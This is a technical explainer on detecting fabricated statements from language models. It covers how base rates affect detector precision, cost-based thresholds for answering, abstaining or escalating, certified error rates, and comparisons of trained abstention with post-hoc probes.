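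The "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, another hard benchmark, is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. karozieminski's *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* gives the rate as 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model that answered 70% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 50% would be wrong on 15% of all questions.

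The next table applies Bayes' rule to some of these rates and one from Prasad and colleagues. The precision column assumes 72% recall at a 10% false positive rate in every row. Nobody has measured that operating point on these models, so the column only shows how much precision depends on the base rate.

| Model and questions | Share wrong or unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, prompts for detailed answers (Prasad and colleagues) | about 35% of items | 80% |
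| GPT-5, random Wikidata subjects (Robertson and colleagues) | 23.9% of facts | 69% |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT traffic with browsing (OpenAI) | 12.9% of claims | 52% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning), ChatGPT traffic with browsing (OpenAI) | 4.5% of claims | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), representative ChatGPT prompts (Aigazine) | 0.8% of claims | 5% |

Training a detector requires many examples of fabrication, so researchers tend to choose weaker models and prompts that encourage invention. Precision measured under those conditions will be much higher than in ordinary use. An operator should estimate the base rate from a random sample of all the system's own answers, not only the flagged ones.

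### The same problem in intrusion detection

This problem also arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that scans a computer system's activity logs for signs of a break-in.

Axelsson imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. There are about two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is about 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of only 1 in 100,000, its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be 66%. With a recall of 70%, precision would be 58%.

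At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and counts about 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones. An officer could perhaps investigate them all, but Axelsson expected that after so many false alarms the officer would learn to ignore every alarm.

The paper's main conclusion is that the false positive rate limits how useful such a detector can be. *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012), a set of lecture slides, quotes the paper's advice to measure false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not the number of false alarms that could occur. For the probe at a base rate of 1%, this means reporting about 14 false flags for every fabrication caught, which is much more informative to an operator than "a 10% false positive rate".

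A 1% base rate for fabrications is 500 times Axelsson's base rate for intrusions, so a detector needs an r/f of only 99 to reach 50% precision, compared with about 50,000 for the intrusion detector. The probe's r/f of 7.2 is still far below 99. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in intrusions. Language models that write longer answers with fewer errors would lower the base rate in much the same way.

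### When low precision is good enough

A false alarm does little harm if responding to it takes little effort. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar point about security. Acting on every signal wastes a lot of effort because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes a compromise in which the operator sets a waiting time before acting on a signal.

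With a language model, a flag can just trigger another check, as in Prasad and colleagues' rewriting system. A false alarm may then add no more than a short exchange.

A precision of 7% is still useful for choosing which statements to check. At a base rate of 1%, checking statements at random means reviewing about 100 for each fabrication found. Checking only flagged statements reduces that to about 15. A flagged statement is roughly 22 times as likely to be fabricated as an unflagged one. But checking only flagged statements never catches the 28% of fabrications that the probe misses.

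However, the second check has to be good at clearing true statements. Suppose it is about as accurate as Obeso and colleagues' labelling system was in their test with planted errors. At a base rate of 1%, the probe flags 72 fabrications and 990 true statements out of 10,000. The check confirms about 58 of the fabrications but wrongly rejects about 156 of the true statements, so only 27% of the statements that fail both tests are fabricated.

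Even that may be optimistic, because it assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Both could easily get an obscure but true statement wrong. A newer model with better search would presumably reject fewer true statements, which would raise precision.

In an answer with 60 sound items, the probe triggers six unnecessary checks on average. That may be fine if each check is a quick web search, but probably not if each one goes to a lawyer. If the system instead deletes flagged statements without checking them, at a base rate of 1% it deletes about 14 true statements for every fabrication.

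## Where should the threshold be set, and how should it change with the stakes?

A system should act on a possible fabrication when acting does less harm, on average, than letting the statement through. If it can only answer or abstain, and a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, it should abstain once the chance of fabrication reaches 10%. This calculation is easy, but it is harder to get a trustworthy probability and to agree on how much harm an error does.

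### Answer or abstain

Let p be the chance that an answer is fabricated. A right answer is worth B, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining counts as zero. The average value of answering is

(1 − p) × B − p × L

which is positive only when

p < B / (B + L)

With B = 1, the system should answer only when p is below 0.5 for L = 1, below 0.1 for L = 9, and below 0.01 for L = 99.

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1957 and 1970, in work on recognising patterns such as printed characters by machine. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives its usual form. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for abstaining, and the best policy is to abstain whenever the top answer's chance of being right is 1 − c or less. This is equivalent to the form above when c = B/(B + L).

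They also point out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If c is 0.2, the system answers at a confidence of either 0.88 or 0.96. A detector's scores therefore have to be accurate near the threshold, but can be less accurate elsewhere.

The rule sometimes favours guessing. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) describes prompts that give a model a four-option question and the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. If a right answer earns 4 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a refusal scores zero, the model should refuse only when p, the probability that its answer is wrong, is above 0.8. Even a blind guess is wrong only 75% of the time, so the model should never refuse. If a right answer instead earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, it should refuse whenever p is above 0.2.

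Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose writing such rules into benchmarks. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so L is zero and guessing always pays. Their alternative is to state a confidence target t in the prompt, give 1 point for a right answer and deduct t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. Putting that penalty into Chow's rule gives a threshold of p = 1 − t, so a model should answer exactly when its confidence exceeds t. Targets of 0.5 and 0.9 carry penalties of 1 and 9. (For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.)

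### From a probability to an operating point

Chow's rule applies to a calibrated probability, which already accounts for the base rate, so the break-even p stays the same when a better model fabricates less often. But the cut-off on the detector's raw score has to change, because the same raw score then corresponds to a lower chance of fabrication.

The effect is easier to see on the ROC curve, which plots recall (r) against the false positive rate (f) as the threshold changes. With base rate b, the average loss per statement from misses and false alarms is

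b × (1 − r) × L + (1 − b) × f × B

Lowering the threshold catches more fabrications and also flags more sound statements. This is worthwhile until the next small gain in recall no longer pays for the extra false alarms, which happens where

slope of the ROC curve = (B / L) × (1 − b) / b

Doctors use the same condition. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies it to choose cut-offs for liver stiffness, replacing B with the harm of treatment and L with its benefit.

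The next table applies the condition to the LoRA probe from the previous section, at a base rate of 5%. It again assumes that the scores of sound and fabricated items follow two bell curves of equal width, so the figures are approximate.

| Cost of a wrong answer (B = 1) | Abstain above p = | False positive rate | Recall | Share of all items withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 26% | 2% |
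| 9 | 0.1 | 9% | 70% | 12% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 48% | 97% | 51% |

The 10% false positive rate that Obeso and colleagues report is therefore about right if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be about 50 times as bad. At the highest ratio in the table, the system withholds half of everything it writes, and more than 90% of what it withholds is sound. Few people would use such a system, which is a good reason to have responses other than withholding.

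Some researchers pick the threshold that maximises recall minus the false positive rate, known as Youden's index, to avoid deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but this choice still implies a ratio between the two. The index is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, which is the best point only if L/B equals (1 − b)/b. At a base rate of 5% that treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1% as 99 times as bad. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* argues that these ratios may have nothing to do with what the decision-maker wants, and that they change whenever someone uses the test on a different population.

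### Choosing among several responses

When there are more than two possible responses, the designer writes the expected loss of each as a function of p. In an invented example, delivering a correct answer has a loss of 0. A search adds 0.1 and misses 40% of fabrications, while escalating to a person adds 5 and misses 10%. Delivering a fabrication adds 5 when the stakes are low and 500 when they are high. Abstaining also has a higher loss when the stakes are high, because the user needs the answer more.

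| Response | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5p | 500p |
| Check by search | 0.1 + 2p | 0.1 + 200p |
| Escalate to a person | 5 + 0.5p | 5 + 50p |
| Abstain | 1 | 20 |

The expected loss from each response is a straight line in p, and the best response is the one whose line is lowest at the statement's p. The thresholds are the points where the lowest lines cross. At low stakes, passing and checking have the same expected loss when 5p = 0.1 + 2p, or p = 0.033, and checking and abstaining have the same expected loss at p = 0.45. The system therefore passes statements below 0.033, checks those up to 0.45 and abstains above that. It never escalates, because the loss assigned to a reviewer's time is five times the loss from abstaining.

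At high stakes, the system checks above 0.0003, escalates above 0.033 and abstains above 0.30. If no reviewer were available, it would have to start abstaining at about 0.10, so the reviewer is what allows it to answer in the range from 0.10 to 0.30. (These lines assume that a reviewer is always free, which later sections take up.)

The table below applies these thresholds to the LoRA probe's flags, using the chances of fabrication worked out in the previous section.

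| Base rate | Probe's output | Chance of fabrication | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Flag | 64% | Abstain | Abstain |
| 20% | No flag | 7.2% | Check | Escalate |
| 5% | Flag | 27% | Check | Escalate |
| 5% | No flag | 1.6% | Pass | Check |
| 1% | Flag | 7% | Check | Escalate |
| 1% | No flag | 0.3% | Pass | Check |

When the stakes are high, every statement gets at least a search, even if the probe doesn't flag it and the model fabricates only 1% of its statements. The probe is still useful, but only for deciding how much scrutiny a statement gets. A system that used the probe's score, rather than just whether it crossed a single threshold, could probably let the lowest-scoring statements through without a search.

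The example also overstates the benefit of the search, because it assumes that checking never rejects a sound statement. Suppose it rejects 15.8% of them, as Obeso and colleagues' labelling system did, and that each wrongly rejected statement adds a loss of 1. The low-stakes formula for checking becomes 0.1 + 0.158(1 − p) + 2p, and the threshold for starting a check rises from 0.033 to 0.082. At a base rate of 1%, the system should then ignore the probe's flags.

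### Setting a maximum error rate

Many operators would find it easier to name an acceptable error rate, such as at most 5% of delivered answers being wrong, than to put a number on the harm an error does. The share of delivered answers that are wrong is the selective risk, and the share of questions the system answers is the coverage.

The two approaches are closely related. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three goals: minimising total cost, maximising coverage at a fixed selective risk, and minimising selective risk at a fixed coverage. They prove that the best strategy for each goal is to rank cases by their chance of error and reject those above a threshold. An operator who chooses an error rate is therefore also choosing a cost ratio, perhaps without knowing it.

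A limit on selective risk applies to the average error rate across delivered answers. A system can meet a 5% limit even if half of its delivered answers have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other half have a 9% chance. The limit therefore gives little protection to a lawyer who asks a difficult question, because the risk for that answer may be nearly twice the average.

To choose the threshold, an operator needs a calibration set, meaning a sample of past answers that someone has graded. It isn't enough to pick a threshold at which 5% of the accepted answers in the sample were wrong, since the true rate could easily be higher. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, deal with this in three steps:

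1. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers in the calibration set and the errors among them.
2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, which allows for bad luck in the sample.
3. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target, or report that the target is unattainable.

For a single candidate threshold, 59 accepted answers with no errors are enough to certify, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5%. Certifying 1% takes 299 error-free answers, and certifying 0.1% takes 2,995. These figures use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound, one of two that Dong and Shinnou test. With the other, the simpler Hoeffding bound, certifying even 5% would take 600 error-free answers. Trying many thresholds requires more data, because each additional threshold is another chance for one to pass by luck. High-stakes targets therefore need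 many graded answers, and fabrications that the graders miss make the certified rate too low.

The theorem guarantees, with a probability the operator chooses, that the method returns either no threshold or one whose true error rate is within the target. It holds for any uncertainty score, however badly calibrated, but it assumes that future cases are exchangeable with the calibration set, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of questions and the same model. A model update or a new group of users can break that assumption, and a later section covers how to detect this.

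Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy as the score. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 11.5% of the time when it answered every question. With a 5% error target and the binomial bound, it answered 72% of the questions and was wrong on 4.2% of those. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 24%, and the method found no acceptable threshold for it in 34 of 100 random splits of the data. With the Hoeffding bound, the method found no acceptable threshold in any split for six of the seven models.

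Failures like these can also make the guarantee less useful when the method does return a threshold. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the method found no threshold in 86 of 100 splits at the 5% target. In the other 14, the average error rate was 5.5%. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts "no threshold" as a success. But if a method rarely returns a threshold, the few it does return may come mostly from lucky samples.

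The experiments also omit a correction used in the proof, which makes the bound for each candidate stricter to allow for multiple candidates. Dong and Shinnou justify the omission by appealing to a procedure that tests candidates in a fixed order. Such a procedure normally stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues through the whole list, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the reported results.

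Related "conformal" methods offer similar guarantees, but the guaranteed quantity varies. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) notes that conformal abstention limits the chance that a question leads to a wrong delivered answer, counting questions the system declines. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets a quarter of those wrong meets a 5% limit of this kind, even though its selective risk is 25%.

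### Ticket routing with explicit costs

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) gives a worked example with explicit costs. The task is to route IT support tickets to one of eight departments. The errors are misclassifications rather than fabrications, but the decision has the same structure. Routing a ticket correctly costs 0, passing it to a person costs 1 and sending it to the wrong department costs 5. If p is the probability of misrouting, automatic routing is worthwhile when 5p is at most 1, so the break-even confidence is 0.80.

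Gupta used 47,837 public tickets, trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, and tried five thresholds on a separate calibration set. A threshold of 0.60 gave the lowest average penalty, well below the theoretical optimum of 0.80. On the test tickets, the average penalty was 0.763 when the system routed everything, 0.556 at a threshold of 0.80, and 0.472 at 0.60. At 0.60, the system still routed 70.5% of tickets automatically, and wrong routes fell from 15.3% to 3.5% of all tickets.

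The classifier was underconfident, which explains the difference. Gupta's figures for coverage and accuracy imply that tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.70 were routed correctly about 85% of the time, above the 80% needed to break even, compared with about 73% for scores between 0.50 and 0.60. Chow's rule was therefore correct for the real probabilities, but 0.80 was the wrong threshold for the raw score. DistilBERT, a small language model that Gupta trained on the same tickets, did best with a threshold of 0.90.

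*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), a pattern recognition paper, shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A fabrication detector could similarly use different cut-offs for dates, people and court cases, if there are enough graded examples of each.

Gupta also prompted four language models to route the tickets and state their confidence. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.0 and was right on 46%. Recalibrating changed every score to 0.48, which is calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser (2025) makes the general point in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone can't fix errors in ranking.

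At the break-even confidence, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every ticket to a person. The eighth routed 19 of 1,000 and sent the rest to a person. The four models were small or older, and their prompts didn't define the departments, so this shouldn't count as evidence against current language models. It does show that Chow's rule works sensibly when the confidence score is poor, because it keeps the system from relying on that score.

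Gupta chose the costs of 0, 1 and 5 as an illustration, and the study assumes that the person always routes the ticket correctly. A real help desk would have to measure its own costs and how often its staff route tickets correctly.

### How can a system know the stakes?

The simplest option is for the application's developer to decide once how bad a missed fabrication is compared with a false alarm. A legal research tool and a pub quiz can run the same model and detector with different thresholds, since one default is unlikely to suit both. If HaluGate's scores were calibrated probabilities, its default threshold of 0.8 would imply that a missed fabrication is only a quarter as bad as a false alarm. That might be acceptable for a quiz, but not for a court filing. One threshold per application may still be too coarse, because someone might use a legal tool to draft a birthday speech.

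Users could instead state the stakes themselves, for instance by asking for answers only when the system is at least 90% sure. Most of the evidence suggests that even capable models don't follow such instructions without extra software. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models difficult exam questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models hardly ever abstained, whatever the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes frontier models as effectively "penalty-blind".

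Wang and colleagues then applied Chow's threshold outside the model, using the model's stated confidence. This improved the average score of all ten models on the hardest questions at high penalties, but every score remained below zero, the score a system would earn by never answering. The stated confidence was far too high, with an average gap from actual accuracy of 47 to 85 percentage points depending on the model, which limits how much even a correct decision rule can help.

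Training can make a model respond to a stated confidence target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, describe what they believe is the first success with a single model and explain why an earlier attempt failed. In both cases, the model answered each training question several times and learned from the differences in reward. The standard algorithm rescales those differences to a common spread. If a set of responses contains only right and wrong answers, for example, the rescaled numbers are the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9, so the model gets no direct signal about the target.

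He and colleagues removed the rescaling. To keep very large penalties from destabilising training, they gradually shrank all the rewards at high targets, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

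An adjustable detector threshold lets operators change the target confidence without retraining the main model. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge a model's finished answers, calibrated it, and released each answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the requested confidence. On TriviaQA, where they had calibrated it, the selector beat a filter based on the original model's own judgement. On a second set of questions, with the calibration unchanged, it still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that always abstained. The threshold may therefore deliver the requested confidence only on the kind of question used in calibration.

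A third possibility is to detect the stakes automatically. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and mental health conversations.

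The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the same job, and used about a millionth of the computation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting noticeably improved the probes.

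These tests were probably easier than real use. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the researchers dropped those it rated ambiguous. Half of the remaining examples were high-stakes, presumably a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. The probe also made some odd mistakes. It flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that "high-stakes" is a fuzzy and subjective category. A probe also only has access to the conversation, so it can't detect that a lawyer plans to file a memo that afternoon unless the lawyer mentions it.

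An imperfect stakes detector can still be useful if the system treats its output as a probability. Suppose 2% of conversations are high-stakes, where a fabrication causes a loss of 500, and the rest are low-stakes, where it causes a loss of 5. At the operating point above, 47% of flagged conversations are high-stakes, so the average loss from a fabrication in a flagged conversation is 236. Only 1.2% of unflagged conversations are high-stakes, but that still raises their average loss from 5 to about 11. The system should therefore start checking statements in unflagged conversations at p = 0.016 instead of 0.033.

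A false alarm about stakes mostly leads to extra checking, which is a reason to set a lower threshold on the stakes probe. McKenzie and colleagues similarly consider the recall at a 1% false positive rate too low for a monitor that acts on users directly, but think rates of 20–40% could be acceptable when an alarm only triggers further analysis.

### When nobody can agree on the costs

All of this requires someone to put a number on harm, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone can. Kalai and colleagues say an ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Franc and colleagues mention cases where errors and rejections are measured in different physical units. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, says the gains and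 losses are impossible to measure in most applications.

Medical statisticians have a partial answer called net benefit, which tests whether a detector is worth using over a whole range of costs. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which applies it to screening for opioid misuse, gives the formula as

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

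Here TP is the number of correct flags, FP is the number of false flags and n is the number of cases. The break-even probability, pt, is Chow's threshold, and pt/(1 − pt) equals B/L. The analyst calculates net benefit for many values of pt and compares the detector with acting on every case and with acting on none.

For the LoRA probe at a base rate of 5%, TP/n is 0.036 and FP/n is 0.095. Acting on its flags beats both simple policies for any pt between 1.6% and 27%. These limits are the chances, given in the previous section, that an unflagged statement and a flagged statement, respectively, are fabricated. Converting the limits to cost ratios shows how precisely an operator needs to know the costs.

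| Base rate | Ignore the flags if a miss costs less than | Treat every statement as flagged if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 false alarms | 13 false alarms |
| 5% | 2.6 false alarms | 61 false alarms |
| 1% | 14 false alarms | 318 false alarms |

At a base rate of 5%, people who think a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm and people who think it is 50 times as bad can agree to act on the flags, though they would still disagree about the best threshold. As the model improves and fabrications become rarer, the range of ratios for which the detector is useful moves higher. At a base rate of 1%, someone who puts the ratio at 5 should ignore the same detector's flags.

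People who understand the decision should choose the range of pt. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots net benefit for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, but draws conclusions only from 0.05 to 0.30. At a threshold of 0.05, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 0.30 it counts about 2.3 times as much.

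An even simpler method is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the costs and seeing how the best decision changes. For an autism screening model, *Label leakage unmasked* reports that the best threshold fell from 0.48 when a miss and a false alarm cost the same to 0.14 when a miss cost five times as much, and recall rose from 50% to 99.8%. Doubling the ratio to 10 to 1 lowered the threshold to 0.02 but barely changed recall or precision. An operator of that model should think hard about whether the ratio is nearer 1 or 5, but needn't worry about whether it is 10 or 20.

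Gupta similarly varied the costs of human handling and wrong routes, testing 16 combinations. In 14 of them, the chosen threshold beat both routing everything and sending everything to a person. In the other two, a wrong route cost the same as human handling or only a little more.

Neither method resolves a conflict between people who stand to lose different things. The operator pays for searches and reviewers, and loses customers if the system declines too often, while the lawyer and the client suffer if an invented case reaches a judge. Suppose the low-stakes figures in the earlier example apply to the operator and the high-stakes figures apply to the lawyer. They would choose the same response only when p is below 0.0003 or above 0.45. At p = 0.2, the operator would run a search and the lawyer would want a person to review the flagged output. Averaging their figures would give an answer,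 but the operator would choose the weights.

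## What is gained and lost when the system declines to answer?

Declining to answer prevents many errors, but with current detectors it also blocks many right answers. In one experiment on hard factual questions, a system that stopped at the first alarm prevented 83% of the wrong answers and lost 55% of the right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is and how often the model would otherwise be wrong.

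### How to read a risk–coverage curve

Each threshold gives a system a coverage (the share of questions it answers) and a selective risk (the error rate among those answers). The risk–coverage curve plots these pairs for every threshold. We can draw it by sorting the answers from most to least confident and recording the error rate so far after each one.

At 100% coverage, the curve shows the model's ordinary error rate, say 20%. If the confidence scores carried no information, the curve would be flat at 20%, because dropping answers at random leaves the same mix of right and wrong. With perfect scores, the error rate would stay at zero up to 80% coverage and then climb to 20%. A real detector's curve falls somewhere between these two.

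*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to plot part of a real curve. The figures are for Qwen3-8B answering TriviaQA questions, with confidence scores from a probe. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the other two.

| Coverage | Risk among all answers given | Error rate among the answers added since the previous row |
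|---|---|---|
| 46% | 3.1% | – |
| 60% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 77% | 13.4% | 41% |
| 79% | 14.8% | 59% |

The last column is the one to use for choosing a threshold. At 79% coverage, about 15% of the answers given are wrong, but more than half of those last added to reach that coverage are wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop adding answers once 10% of the newly added ones are wrong. On this curve, that happens at very roughly 50% coverage.

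Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Like AUC, this average includes operating points that nobody would choose.

### The price hidden in a single score

Many studies of abstention report a single number instead of a curve. Any such number must assign a value to "I don't know", and the usual metrics do so implicitly.

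| Score | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | above 0% |
| Hallucination rate, counted as a penalty | 0 | 0 | −1 | never high enough |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 1 | 0 | −1 | above 50% |

An abstention counts as an error in accuracy but as a right answer in the hallucination rate. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate scores it halfway between an error and a right answer. That score is appropriate only if an error does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good, which is true in few applications.

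In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a second answers 80% and gets 90% right. As a share of all questions, the first model has a much lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%) but also much lower accuracy (4.95% against 72%). Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing which answers to withhold, because the second might also be 99% right on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

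A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining questions at random. If it gets 20% of questions wrong and then declines half of them at random, its hallucination rate falls to 10% of all questions, but the answers it still gives are as unreliable as before. Reporting accuracy only on the answered questions avoids this problem but ignores how many questions went unanswered.

Benchmarks can instead assign an explicit score to declining. In KGHaluBench, Robertson and colleagues request three facts and award one point for each correct fact, or one point for declining. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining only if the model would get more than one of the three facts right on average.

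### Stopping at the first alarm

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with one verifiable answer each. Their system stopped the model as soon as any token's score passed the threshold and returned "I don't know" or a similar reply.

Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. The table converts these rates to counts per 1,000 questions.

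| Per 1,000 questions | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| Declined | 239 | 809 |

Someone who asked ten of these questions would go from about two right answers and five or six wrong ones to one right, one wrong and eight refusals. The answers the system still gives are wrong half the time, so the user has to check them. The loss of right answers is part of why Obeso and colleagues consider the probes unready for production.

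The pattern was similar for the other four models. Across all five, monitoring prevented 80–87% of wrong answers but also 46–71% of right ones. Llama-3.1-8B was unusual in attempting only 10% of the questions even without monitoring. With monitoring, it attempted 2%, or about 22 per 1,000 questions, and half of those answers were right.

SimpleQA is much harder than ordinary use, so its base rate of errors is unusually high. If only 5% of answers were wrong and the system withheld the same shares of right and wrong answers as it did here, then out of 1,000 answers it would withhold about 41 of the 50 wrong ones and 519 of the 950 right ones. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a model's right answers to easy questions should get lower scores than its right answers to hard ones. Even so, the system discards more right answers for each error it prevents as the model becomes more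 accurate.

Stopping at the first flag works even less well for long answers, because each added item is another chance for a false alarm, and the system would rarely finish a memo with dozens of accurate items.

### Is it better to train the model to abstain?

A developer can train the model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise answer wrongly, instead of putting a detector outside the model. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA.

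A trained model answers a fixed share of questions, called its coverage, while an outside detector's coverage varies with its threshold. To compare their error rates, the researchers set the threshold so that the detector declined exactly as many questions as the trained model. They call this matched coverage.

At a fixed coverage, there are only two ways to have fewer wrong answers: answer better, or withhold more of the answers that would have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues call these answering ability and distinguishing ability. With c for coverage and r₀ for the original model's error rate, the risk is

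risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans is the net share of answered questions that training corrected. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Qwen2.5-7B got about 398 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions wrong. Training with TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones more than abstentions, produced a model that declined 273 of the questions. A threshold on semantic entropy, set so that the original model declined the same number, withheld 237 errors and left 161 among the 727 answers, an error rate of 22.1%. The TruthRL model declined 235 of the questions that the original had got wrong, but its training had also corrected a net 45 answers, which left 118 errors and an error rate of 16.2%.

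TruthRL's advantage here came entirely from getting more answers right, not from better choices about which ones to withhold. The averages over all nine pairs of model and question set show the same pattern. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those declined using semantic entropy. For a cruder score based on the answer's token probabilities, the figure was only 59.5%, so the outside detector must be a good one.

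This suggested a simple alternative, which they call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). They trained each model only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and then fitted a linear probe to its activations at the end of the answer. The table gives the average over the nine pairs.

| Trained method | Coverage | Risk of the trained method | Probe threshold on the original model | Probe threshold on the accuracy-trained model (TAPS) |
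|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 55% | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 56% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 55% | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning trains the model on examples that end with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and UCPO uses a variant of reinforcement learning that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. TAPS clearly did better than both. Its mean risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons.

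TAPS's lead over TruthRL is less solid than it looks because it comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering. TAPS's risk was 5.05 points lower on that model but 0.30 points higher on average on the other two. The 27 comparisons also use the same nine pairs three times, once for each abstention reward. The two methods seem about equally accurate, so the choice would depend on how easily an operator can adjust them.

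Accuracy training often damaged the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe kept working because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. If an operator updates the model but keeps the old probe, the probe may become less reliable.

### Why an outside threshold can follow the stakes

In TruthRL's training, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and "I don't know" earns a. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering earns more than declining whenever p is above (1 + a)/2. For a = −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the break-even points are 25%, 50% and 75%. A model that followed these incentives would answer far fewer questions at a = +0.5 than at a = −0.5.

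The trained models barely changed how often they answered when the reward for abstaining changed. Their average coverage was 55% or 56% in all three cases, and in eight of the nine pairs it varied by less than 5 points. Llama-3.1-8B even answered slightly fewer Natural Questions when abstaining earned −0.5 (74.2%) than when it earned +0.5 (75.5%).

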